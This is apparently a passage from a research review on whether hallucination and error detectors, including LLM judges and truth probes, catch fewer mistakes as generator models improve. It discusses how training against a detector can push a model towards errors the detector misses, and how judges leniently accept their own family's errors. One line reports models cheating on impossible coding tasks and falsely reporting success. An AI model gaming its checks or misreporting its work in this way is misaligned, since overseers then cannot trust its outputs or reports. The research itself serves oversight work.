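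Stronger models also make more coherent mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used a separate language model to look for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and found fewer of them in the output of stronger generators. In the examples they examined, a strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake to a wrong answer. A judge that relies on contradictions then has little evidence of the error, and Zhou and colleagues did find that errors from stronger generators were harder to detect.

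In references, the mix of errors can vary widely between models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* reports that 55% of responses cited invented papers, and another 16% cited a real paper with a working identifier but got its authors, journal or year wrong. In the second group, the first author was typically right and the model had invented the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% of responses cited invented papers and 57% described real papers wrongly. A detector that searches for the title would therefore catch most of the errors in the full set but miss most of Sonnet's. A detector that compared the whole reference with the database record could catch both kinds.

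Subtler errors, such as misdescribing a real paper, can also become less common. Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers about as often as Sonnet 4.5 but misdescribed them in only 23% of responses.

Harder tasks can change the mix of errors in other ways. In *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), which tests calculations with matrices (grids of numbers), Gemini 3.0 Pro made no sign errors, while the weakest tier of models made 82% of all sign errors. But when the matrices grew from 3×3 to 5×5, sign errors fell from 33% to 17% of all failures, and hallucinated results rose from 17% to 47%. *LinAlg-Bench* interprets this as models abandoning the calculation instead of making mistakes while carrying it out. A made-up result may be easier to catch than one wrong sign, so a better model working on harder problems doesn't necessarily leave subtler errors.

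### A filter passes the errors it misses

Errors can become harder to catch even if the generator stays the same. Suppose a company runs the detector from the first example on the older model's answers and withholds everything it flags. The detector misses 8 of the 160 obvious errors and 24 of the 40 subtle ones, so subtle errors make up 75% of the remaining errors, up from 20%. A second detector with the same sensitivities, whose misses were unrelated to the first one's, would catch 54% of the remaining errors, compared with 84% of the original ones. Running the first detector again at the same threshold would catch none of them, assuming it gives the same answer each time.

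Cervical smear tests show this selection in reverse. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed data on 1,781 women, some screened routinely and others referred to a clinic because an earlier smear had looked abnormal. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this kind of selection a referral filter. The smear's sensitivity was 70% in the screening group and 93% in the clinic group. Part of the gap came from staff knowing the patients' histories, and when pathologists read the smears without that knowledge, the figures were 75% and 89%. Similarly, a benchmark made from errors that a detector had already flagged would overstate the detector's sensitivity.

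Adding more detectors helps only if they miss different errors. In *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017) suppose that 80% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis have an antibody called rheumatoid factor. A perfect test for the antibody would find all of those patients but miss the other 20%, however many times a doctor repeated it.

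Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives a formula for AI checkers with a shared blind spot. Let $\alpha$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, and $c$ the share of those errors that no checker of a given type can see. Each of $m$ checkers catches a share $s$ of the remaining errors, independently of the others. If someone fixes every error that a checker flags, the share of outputs still wrong is

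$$\alpha_{\text{out}} = \alpha\left[c + (1-c)(1-s)^m\right].$$

With $\alpha = 10\%$, $c = 20\%$ and $s = 50\%$, one checker leaves 6% of outputs wrong and three leave 3%, but adding more checkers can never bring that below 2%. Sensitivity also falls, from 40% for the first checker to 17% for a fourth, because two thirds of the errors that reach the fourth are in the blind spot.

Real checkers are also far from independent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in training, reports that nine leading language-model judges made the same mistakes so often that together they were worth about two independent votes.

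### Training against a detector can create errors it misses

Developers also use detectors to score a model's answers during training, and adjust the model to produce more of what scores well. Suppose an unflagged answer earns 1 point and a flagged one earns 0. With the detector from the first example, a sound answer earns 0.95 on average, a subtle error 0.60 and an obvious error 0.05. Training therefore favours the sound answer when the model can solve the problem, but it may favour a subtle error when the model can't, because that may be the best-scoring response available.

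A filter can only remove errors, but training can also turn obvious errors into subtle ones. If training left 10 of the older model's 160 obvious errors unchanged, turned 13 into subtle errors and fixed the other 137, the model would make 53 subtle errors in total, the number at which the detector misses more errors than before.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about people who review research by AI systems. If developers train those systems to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes should be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice. The argument is theoretical, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are still relatively easy to catch.

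More direct evidence shows that training can exploit a detector's weaknesses. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers trained a model against a *process reward model*, a checker that scores each step of a solution. When they rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in score disappeared. If the rephrasing kept the reasoning intact, much of the gain came from wording that the checker scored highly. The figure doesn't measure how many errors that wording concealed.

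### Why detectors might keep up

Probes may work better on stronger models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified model and proves that training it to predict text can produce a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones. This direction helps with prediction because the model can rely more on what it has learned when the preceding text is true. If larger models separate true from false more cleanly, a probe should be able to distinguish them more easily.

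*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) tested a detector that reads a model's internal signals and found it more accurate on the larger versions of both Gemma 2 and Llama 2. For Gemma 2, accuracy rose from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 78% at 9 billion. For Llama 2, it rose from 66% at 7 billion to 70% at 13 billion. All of these models are small and old by current standards.

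The signal that probes detect may also depend on familiar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them, then trained new probes on the altered versions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original statements of one simple dataset and fell as the wording became less familiar. Outdated probes can't explain the drop, since the new probes were trained on the altered statements. Larger Llama models were no more robust, and perhaps less so.

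Later training can also change how a model represents truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that training a text predictor to be a chat assistant moved *sycophantic* lies (false statements that please the user) further from other falsehoods in the model's activations. Probes that worked across most kinds of truth failed on these lies.

Newer judges also tend to be better, but only up to a point. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, accuracy generally rose with a judge's own ability to solve the problems, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared three judges on advanced mathematics, and the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4, marked nearly everything correct. Yet all three, including the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified Sonnet's errors more easily than those of the stronger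 models.

Errors can also be harder to catch when the same new model both generates and judges the answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models', even after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

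Finally, some errors may stay obvious. On three difficult benchmarks, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) classed about 44% of models' errors as technical problems, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving out a required element, rather than failures of reasoning. A program that redoes the arithmetic can catch a miscalculation however good the generator is. Missing elements may be harder to catch, given the results on omissions.

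Models also still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that invented references accounted for 35% of responses from the five tested models released in 2026. *ResearchMath-14K* suggests that the problem may persist because developers trained models to cite sources they find with a search tool. When the tool is unavailable, the models may still cite sources and invent the references.

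Models still misbehave in crude ways. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | What researchers should find if it dominates |
|---|---|
| Easy errors disappear first | A fixed detector's overall sensitivity falls on newer models, but its sensitivity to each kind of error stays about the same. It need not miss more errors in total. |
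| Filters pass what they miss | Sensitivity falls as soon as the filter is in use, even with the same generator. Detectors that use different evidence lose much less. |
| Training favours undetected errors | The detector used in training may miss more errors in total on the same tasks. Unrelated detectors still catch many of them, and similar models trained without the detector don't show the change. |
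| Stronger models represent truth more clearly | Probes retrained on each new model improve. Old probes may still fail, and text checkers gain nothing. |
| Judges improve too | A newer judge catches more errors from the same generator. A fixed judge does not improve. |
| Some errors stay obvious | Even a fixed detector loses little sensitivity on ordinary output. |

A fall in overall sensitivity fits any of the first three rows, so researchers need to know which kinds of error the detector missed. In the first example, the old sensitivities and the new case mix predict an overall sensitivity of 51%. If researchers measured that figure, the change in case mix could explain the whole loss. A measurement of 35% would mean that the detector had also become worse at catching errors of the same kind, or that the newer model was making errors that fit neither old category.

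## Do hallucination checkers do worse on text from newer models?

Researchers were marking errors in machine-written news summaries well before today's chatbots existed, so there is a fairly long record of how checkers perform on text from newer models. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine sets of human judgements into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorted the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them.

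### Three generations of summaries

The oldest models in AggreFact predate the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The next oldest are early transformers such as GPT-2. The newest are T5, BART and PEGASUS, which were the best summarisers of their day but are now old. The articles come from two news collections, CNN/DM (CNN and the *Daily Mail*) and XSum (the BBC).

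Tang and colleagues ran nine checkers on the summaries. Some test whether the article implies each sentence of the summary. Others, such as QAFactEval, generate questions from the summary and compare the summary's answers with the article's. Four prompt ChatGPT for a verdict or a score.

For each checker that gives a score, the researchers set a separate threshold for every dataset and model generation, using summaries outside the test set. An outdated threshold therefore can't explain a lower result on newer summaries. A change in the share of summaries with errors can't explain it either, because balanced accuracy gives flawed and sound summaries equal weight as groups.

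| Balanced accuracy | Oldest models | Early transformers | T5, BART, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| CNN/DM, average of nine checkers | 72.6% | 66.9% | 59.8% |
| XSum, QAFactEval | 60.5% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| XSum, average of eight checkers | 58.3% | 62.8% | 60.1% |

(The XSum average leaves out one checker because its developers had trained it on some of the older summaries.)

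On CNN/DM, all nine checkers did worse on summaries from the newest models than on those from the oldest. Tang and colleagues put the average drop at about 10 points, though the drop in their published scores is nearly 13. They attribute it to the oldest models' obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, which newer models had largely stopped making. About 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries came from the oldest models, so developers could raise a checker's overall score by catching errors that were already disappearing. Tang and colleagues concluded that much of the recent progress in checkers came from catching such errors.

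The drop is more certain for the average of the nine checkers than for any one of them. When the researchers pooled the newest CNN/DM summaries and used a single threshold per checker, the average was 61%, about the same as before. But QAFactEval's score rose from 62% to 68%, and that of another checker, SummaC-Conv, fell from 70% to 61%.

Accuracy did not decline this way on XSum, probably because it was already low. The checkers averaged only 58% on the oldest models, not far above chance. XSum summaries rephrase the article more freely and contain more errors, and Tang and colleagues found that checkers tend to give even accurate XSum summaries low scores. The mix of errors also changed little. In every generation, about 70% of XSum errors involved adding information that was not in the article rather than misreporting information that was. On the newest models, the checkers averaged about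 60% on both collections, so CNN/DM had become about as hard as XSum.

Some of the drop on CNN/DM may be due to the annotators, because different teams annotated different generations of summaries. One of the nine datasets, for example, covers only the newest models. Teams can also label the same text differently, as two did when they annotated the same XSum summaries and reported very different mixes of error types. If one team was stricter than another, that could change a checker's score, as could the change in models.

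### Ranking good translations

Machine translation offers a similar test, because translations have improved a great deal and researchers score them with automatic metrics. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) used data in which professional linguists had marked every error as minor or major. It measured how well each metric's ranking of several translations of the same passage matched the linguists' ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

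For English to German, all 14 metrics in this comparison scored lower when none of the translations had a major error than when the translations varied in quality. COMET, a widely used metric, fell from 0.46 to 0.20. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, held up best, falling from 0.46 to 0.37.

Some of this is unavoidable, because good translations have nearly equal scores and often tie, so even an excellent metric would rank them less reliably. Agrawal and colleagues therefore also tested whether metrics give a top score to translations in which the linguists found no errors, which doesn't require ranking near-equals. Nine of the 15 metrics in this second test did not. GEMBA-MQM did best here too, but it often rated GPT-4's own translations as flawless when the linguists had found errors in them. This resembles the leniency that *Verification Mirage* measured in judges of medical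 answers, and it means that a metric's accuracy can depend on which model produced the translation as well as on how good the translation is.

### FaithBench and the choice of hard cases

By 2024, the summarisers in AggreFact were out of date. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries from ten newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had 11 annotators mark the hallucinations. The twelve checkers they tested scored between 45% and 58% in balanced accuracy. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 56%.

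Bao and colleagues chose cases on which checkers disagreed, so these figures don't show that checkers no longer work on modern text in general. They ran five popular checkers on a large pool of summaries and kept passages where the checkers disagreed about at least seven of each passage's ten summaries. They reasoned that annotators' time was better spent on these than on obvious errors, which software can already catch.

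Selecting summaries that checkers disagree on pushes their accuracy towards 50%, however good they are. Suppose two checkers are each right about 90% of summaries and make unrelated mistakes. They disagree on about 18% of summaries, and exactly one of them is right each time, so their average accuracy on a benchmark made only of disagreements is 50%. With five checkers, the average need not be exactly 50%, but the effect is similar.

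This can't be the whole explanation, because checkers that played no part in the selection did poorly too. Three versions of MiniCheck, a small trained checker, scored 51% to 55%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 58%, so the cases do seem to be hard in general. But Bao and colleagues warn that their results, which apply only to challenging summaries, may not hold for summaries as a whole. FaithBench also has no older models to compare with, so it can't show whether hard cases have become more common.

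The selection may make FaithBench too easy in one respect. In the example with two checkers, a rule that keeps only disagreements drops the 1% of summaries that both get wrong. FaithBench likewise leaves out most errors that all five checkers missed, and these may be the subtlest ones.

The labels are also uncertain. When annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose substantially only after they discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that even experienced people overlook hallucinations. They added a "questionable" label for disputed cases and a "benign" label for additions that are true but missing from the article. When scoring the checkers, they counted questionable cases as errors but not benign ones, so a checker could lose marks on cases the annotators found hard to classify.

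### The same checkers on older and newer text

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) ran the same set of checkers on four collections of summaries, which allows a direct comparison of older and newer text. The table shows five of the checkers, each reading a whole summary at once. HHEM-1.0 (184 million parameters), AlignScore (355 million) and MiniCheck (7 billion) are trained checkers. GPT-4o and o3-mini are general models prompted to judge the summaries.

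| Balanced accuracy | AggreFact (T5, BART, PEGASUS) | RAGTruth (GPT-4, Llama 2 and others) | TofuEval (GPT-3.5, Vicuna and others) | FaithBench (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

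HHEM-1.0 and AlignScore did well on the older summaries in AggreFact but were close to chance on summaries by GPT-4 and its contemporaries. GPT-4o and the larger MiniCheck did about equally well on both. The newer summaries were harder mostly for small checkers, whose developers had little human-annotated text from modern models to train on.

All five did badly on FaithBench, as expected from how Bao and colleagues chose its cases. GPT-4o's score there may be particularly unfair, because it was one of the checkers they used to select cases.

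A checker's score also depends on whether it reads a summary whole or one claim at a time. When Tamber and colleagues split each summary into separate claims and checked each one, HHEM-1.0's score rose from 53% to 66% on RAGTruth and from 51% to 59% on FaithBench. One wrong detail in an otherwise sound summary may hardly affect the score for the whole text, but it can decide the score of a single claim. However, GPT-4o did worse on RAGTruth with a claim-by-claim prompt than when it read the whole summary.

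Judges have also improved on the same older text. In Tang and colleagues' test of summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS, ChatGPT scored 50% on CNN/DM and 56% on XSum when prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4o scored 80% on summaries by the same three models with a similar prompt. Someone who upgraded the judge between 2023 and 2024 could have seen accuracy rise even as the generators improved.

These comparisons are weaker because the datasets differ in more than the age of the generator. TofuEval, for instance, uses meeting transcripts, while AggreFact uses news. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under a common procedure and found that accuracy depended on the type of task as well as the generator. But differences in task don't easily explain why HHEM-1.0 scored 53% and GPT-4o 85% on the same summaries.

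A weak checker can distort rankings of models as well as individual verdicts. Vectara, the company behind HHEM, uses a later version of it to rank models by how often they hallucinate. Tamber and colleagues compared that ranking with one based on human annotations of ten models. The order differed for 16 of the 45 possible pairs of models.

An alternative, FaithJudge, gives a language model judge other summaries of the same article, with the errors that annotators marked in them. With o3-mini as the judge, it reached 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, compared with 69% for the best checker without such examples. It caught 81% of clear hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13% of fully sound summaries. It caught a larger share of hallucinations when the judge was given more annotated examples.

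So a judge can detect most of the FaithBench errors if it has seen what went wrong in other summaries of the same article. Some of the passages were written to mislead models, for example by describing two unrelated people in the same profession, so several models may well have made the same mistake. Because FaithJudge needs annotated summaries of the same article, it can assess each new model on a fixed set of articles but can't check summaries of other articles.

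### Are the remaining errors subtler?

The results so far show how well checkers work, but not how the errors themselves have changed. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *HalluHard*. They asked models difficult questions and follow-ups about law, medicine, research and programming, and told them to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then looked up each source and read its full text.

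The judge counted reference failures, where the source does not exist or the model got its details wrong, and content failures, where the source does not support the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

A claim can fail in both ways, because an invented source can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from all faulty claims gives the share of claims whose cited source is real but does not support them. The table shows this share for research questions.

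| | Wrong or invented source | Real source, unsupported claim | Second kind as a share of all faulty claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 76% |

Web search removed more than three quarters of the wrong or invented sources for both models. For GPT-5.2, the share of claims whose sources were real but didn't support them stayed almost unchanged. This is close to the example in which a new model makes far fewer obvious errors and just as many subtle ones. For Opus 4.5, both kinds of error became less common, but the subtler kind made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

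The difference between the two models may come from what they cite. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so the models had less chance to check the details.

This comparison shows only the effect of a search tool, not of a new generation of model. Newer models did make fewer errors without search. On research questions, the share of faulty claims fell from 87% for GPT-5 to 75% for GPT-5.2, both with reasoning on. Onweller and colleagues found that most links work but many claims lack support, which suggests a similar mix of errors in other models that search the web.

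Unsupported claims also seem to be harder for automatic checkers. Fan and colleagues compared three of them with two human annotators on about 120 claims:

| Agreement with the human annotators | Does the source exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an earlier checker | 94.0% | 81.8% |
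| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

All three checkers were less reliable on content than on references, whereas the annotators agreed about equally often on both. The annotators read the papers, which took about ten hours. SAFE uses only the short extracts that a search engine returns, which often leave out the relevant passage. With so few claims, the percentages are uncertain, and we can't tell from agreement rates whether the checkers missed errors or raised false alarms. But the pattern supports the idea that a checker's accuracy would fall as invented sources became rarer, unless it read the sources more thoroughly.

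### Planted and natural errors

A checker can seem to get worse from one benchmark to another even when the generator has not changed. One common cause is a switch from planted errors to natural ones. Belikova and Rykov distinguish the two: researchers insert planted errors, while models make natural errors in ordinary use.

Planting errors is cheap, and the researchers know in advance which texts are supposed to be faulty. But the errors can carry traces of how they were made. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, show this with HaluEval, a popular benchmark whose creators told ChatGPT to write plausible but wrong answers. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct):

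$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}.$$

A trained text classifier had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, whose errors ChatGPT wrote, but only 66% to 69% on two benchmarks of natural errors. One of these, RAGTruth, contains text from models about as old as that version of ChatGPT. A company that validated its checker on HaluEval would see a large drop on real output and might blame newer models, although much the same drop occurs on text from 2023.

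Labels for planted errors can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may fail to hallucinate when told to, and that the supposedly sound answers may contain natural errors that nobody has marked.

Natural errors were hard to catch even when models were much weaker. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) studied 800 chatbot answers from real conversations between April and August 2023. Annotators found hallucinations in 31% of the answers, and in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers. The best language model tested as a detector had an F1 of about 64%. Flagging every answer would give 48%, and pairs of annotators agreed with an average F1 of 74%. The detector therefore fell well short of human agreement on text from models that are now more than three years old. So a low score on natural errors from a current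 model is not enough to show that its errors are unusually subtle.

The gap between planted and natural errors isn't always large. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors trained on errors planted in scientific peer reviews. Changing which language model planted the errors changed F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average in the main detection task. On 1,161 real reviews, one detector caught all 20 errors that annotators had identified, but with so few errors, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 83%. It also wrongly flagged 22% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so more than nine in ten flags were false alarms.

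### How other benchmark flaws affect the comparison

Some benchmarks test a detector on text that the model under study didn't write. This matters little for text checkers but a lot for detectors that read a model's internal signals. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that four of six widely used datasets, including HaluEval, place ready-made correct and hallucinated answers in the prompt. A crude comparison of the answers' words, without access to any model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. One probe scored 0.96 there but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The model was the same both times, so the drop came from changing the test.

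Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which is roughly chance, although their results table lists one method at 0.39 and another at 0.78. They tested mainly probes and consistency checks, so their result is weak evidence about checkers that compare an answer with its source. Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o was good at comparing RAGTruth's summaries with their sources.

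RAGTruth has its own flaw when researchers combine its three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data. Models make far more errors on the business descriptions. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The rule's AUROC was 0.71, while the leading detectors in the comparison scored 0.70 to 0.75.

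A shortcut like this can hide a decline. The table shows the AUROC of ReDeEP, a detector that reads internal signals, on an older and a newer Llama model.

| ReDeEP's AUROC | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks combined | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Questions | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Business descriptions | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The combined score rose slightly, although the detector did a little worse on both questions and summaries. Llama 3 made errors in only 22% of its summaries but 88% of its business descriptions, so the type of task had become a better clue to whether an answer was wrong. The differences within each task are small and may be due to chance. But the combined score is far above all three separate scores, so it mostly reflects the difference between tasks. If a model made equally few errors on every task, the type of task would no longer be a clue,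 and the detector would seem to fail even if each error was as easy to spot as before.

Tamber and colleagues' comparison avoids this shortcut because it uses only RAGTruth's summaries, but their AggreFact figures may have a similar problem. XSum summaries contain more errors than CNN/DM summaries and also tend to get lower scores from checkers. If the researchers applied one threshold to both collections, a checker could gain accuracy just by telling the collections apart. HHEM-1.0's fall from 79% to 53% might then overstate how much accuracy it lost on newer text, although its near-chance score on RAGTruth would be unaffected.

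F1 scores are also hard to compare across models because they depend on how often each model makes errors. Take a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. Its F1 is 81% if 35% of outputs contain an error, 59% if 10% do, and 14% if 1% do, even though it is equally good at telling errors from sound outputs in all three cases. This may partly explain why F1 fell to about 40% in *Grounding Probes* (2026) when researchers applied probes to text from two generators that made errors only about 10% of the time. Studies that report only F1 will tend to show detectors getting worse as models make fewer errors.

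Newer benchmarks may also have harder tasks. The longest source text has about 2,800 characters in RAGTruth's question-answering task and about 94,000 in TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues, who built TRIVIA+, also chose questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, expecting more hallucinations there. A checker may score lower on TRIVIA+ because the source texts are longer or because the questions were selected for difficulty.

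Even the unit of scoring can change a result. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, names or whole sentences. Comparing a 2022 benchmark score with one from 2026 therefore reveals little about whether errors have become subtler, unless the task, labels and measure are the same.

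## Do checkers of reasoning miss more errors when the solver is stronger?

Problems with known answers allow a closer comparison than summaries do, because different models can attempt the same problem and we can tell from the answer which attempts failed. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve such problems (as generators) and then had the same 15 check the solutions (as detectors). Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. All are now well behind the best models.

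Each solver made 64 attempts at each of 2,347 mathematics problems (from school exercises to olympiad questions), 1,196 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and 901 questions on logic, reading and science. A checker read a problem and one solution without seeing the correct answer, wrote out its reasoning, and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

Strong solvers fail mainly on hard problems, while weak ones also fail on easy ones, so Zhou and colleagues measured sensitivity only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong solution from each solver, then repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

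On mathematics problems, the checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers caught a smaller share of errors as solvers got stronger, and this held in all three subject areas. The same decline appeared when Zhou and colleagues used a checker with 235 billion parameters, used checkers that reason at length before answering, or changed the instructions.

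The drop from 68% to 17% may be larger than usual because Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that strong solvers used as checkers more often accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. But checkers from other families showed the same trend.

Zhou and colleagues gave the checkers written instructions and did not train them on weaker solvers' errors. An outdated training set therefore can't explain the drop, though it might for a checker trained to grade solutions step by step. The stronger solvers' errors must have been harder to catch, or the solutions around them more convincing.

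### A wrong solution that reads well

In one of the problems, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the solver must find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick an odd prime (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one combination), so the answer is 26/36.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including those with an odd sum, and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o started from the false claim that both numbers had to be odd, and correctly calculated 25/36 from there. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated the false claim in its explanation, although it had solved the same problem when checking Llama's attempt.

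*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the same difficulty in proofs, where every step after one wrong assertion can be valid.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, and found fewer of these surface errors in solutions from stronger solvers. However, GPT-4.1-mini is itself an error detector, and it may have overlooked more surface errors in better-written solutions. The count also can't show how much of the drop in checkers' sensitivity is due to fewer surface errors, because that would require measuring sensitivity separately for solutions with and without them.

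Checkers also accepted more of the correct solutions when the solver was stronger, so part of the drop may be because they are more lenient towards everything a strong solver writes. Suppose the false positive rate fell from 15% to 2% (invented figures) while sensitivity fell from 68% to 17%. If scores followed the normal curves used earlier, AUROC would fall only from 0.86 to 0.78. The checker would be somewhat worse at telling flawed solutions from correct ones and much less likely to flag any solution. These checkers gave only a verdict. If they had given a score, someone could have lowered the threshold for flagging to catch some of the missed errors.

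### Harder problems and better checkers

Zhou and colleagues rated each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Checkers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but the share of errors they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. The exceptions were the two checkers that reason at length, which caught a larger share of errors on easier problems.

A checker that compares a solution with its own answer can do worse than guessing. On some hard multiple-choice questions, balanced accuracy fell below 50%. If a question has three options and the checker has settled on a wrong one, it rejects every correct solution and accepts the wrong solutions that agree with it. If solvers picked the two wrong options equally often, it would accept half of the wrong solutions, giving it a sensitivity of 50%, a specificity of zero and a balanced accuracy of 25%.

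Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B discard solutions they judged wrong, then measured what share of the remaining solutions were correct. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the solver got stronger, because both checkers missed most of the errors. With strong solvers, filtering raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 percentage points.

Filtering solutions with a checker improved accuracy more for weaker solvers. On mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. Filtering both models' solutions with GPT-4o reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

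### Could wrong answer keys explain the drop?

Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as wrong if its final answer did not match the benchmark's answer key. When the key is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and a checker that accepts it appears to have missed something. Better solvers make fewer real errors, but the mistakes in the key remain. If a share $e$ of all answers is really wrong and a share $m$ is correct but marked wrong, the share of apparent errors that are really correct answers is

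$$\frac{m}{e+m}.$$

The table assumes that $m$ is 1% and that the checker always catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers.

| True error rate | Apparent errors that are really correct | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 79% |
| 20% | 5% | 77% |
| 5% | 17% | 68% |
| 1% | 50% | 45% |

The checker seems to lose almost half its sensitivity as solvers improve, although it has not changed at all.

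Some of the answer keys in Zhou and colleagues' data are probably wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) mentions reasoning errors in GSM8K, the source of 600 of the mathematics problems, and faulty keys in MMLU-Pro, the source of all the questions on academic subjects. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) also found wrong labels in GSM8K and fourteen other benchmarks.

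The grading guards against rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. If the main grading program rejected a mathematics answer or couldn't read it, other programs rechecked it, and two language models compared it with the key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem, in which a grading program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. But every step of Zhou and colleagues' grading relies on the key being right.

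Problems with wrong answer keys also remain when the comparison is restricted to problems that every solver got wrong at least once. They almost always qualify, because every correct solution is marked wrong. When a strong solver is marked wrong on such a problem, its answer is probably correct, but a weak solver may have made a real mistake.

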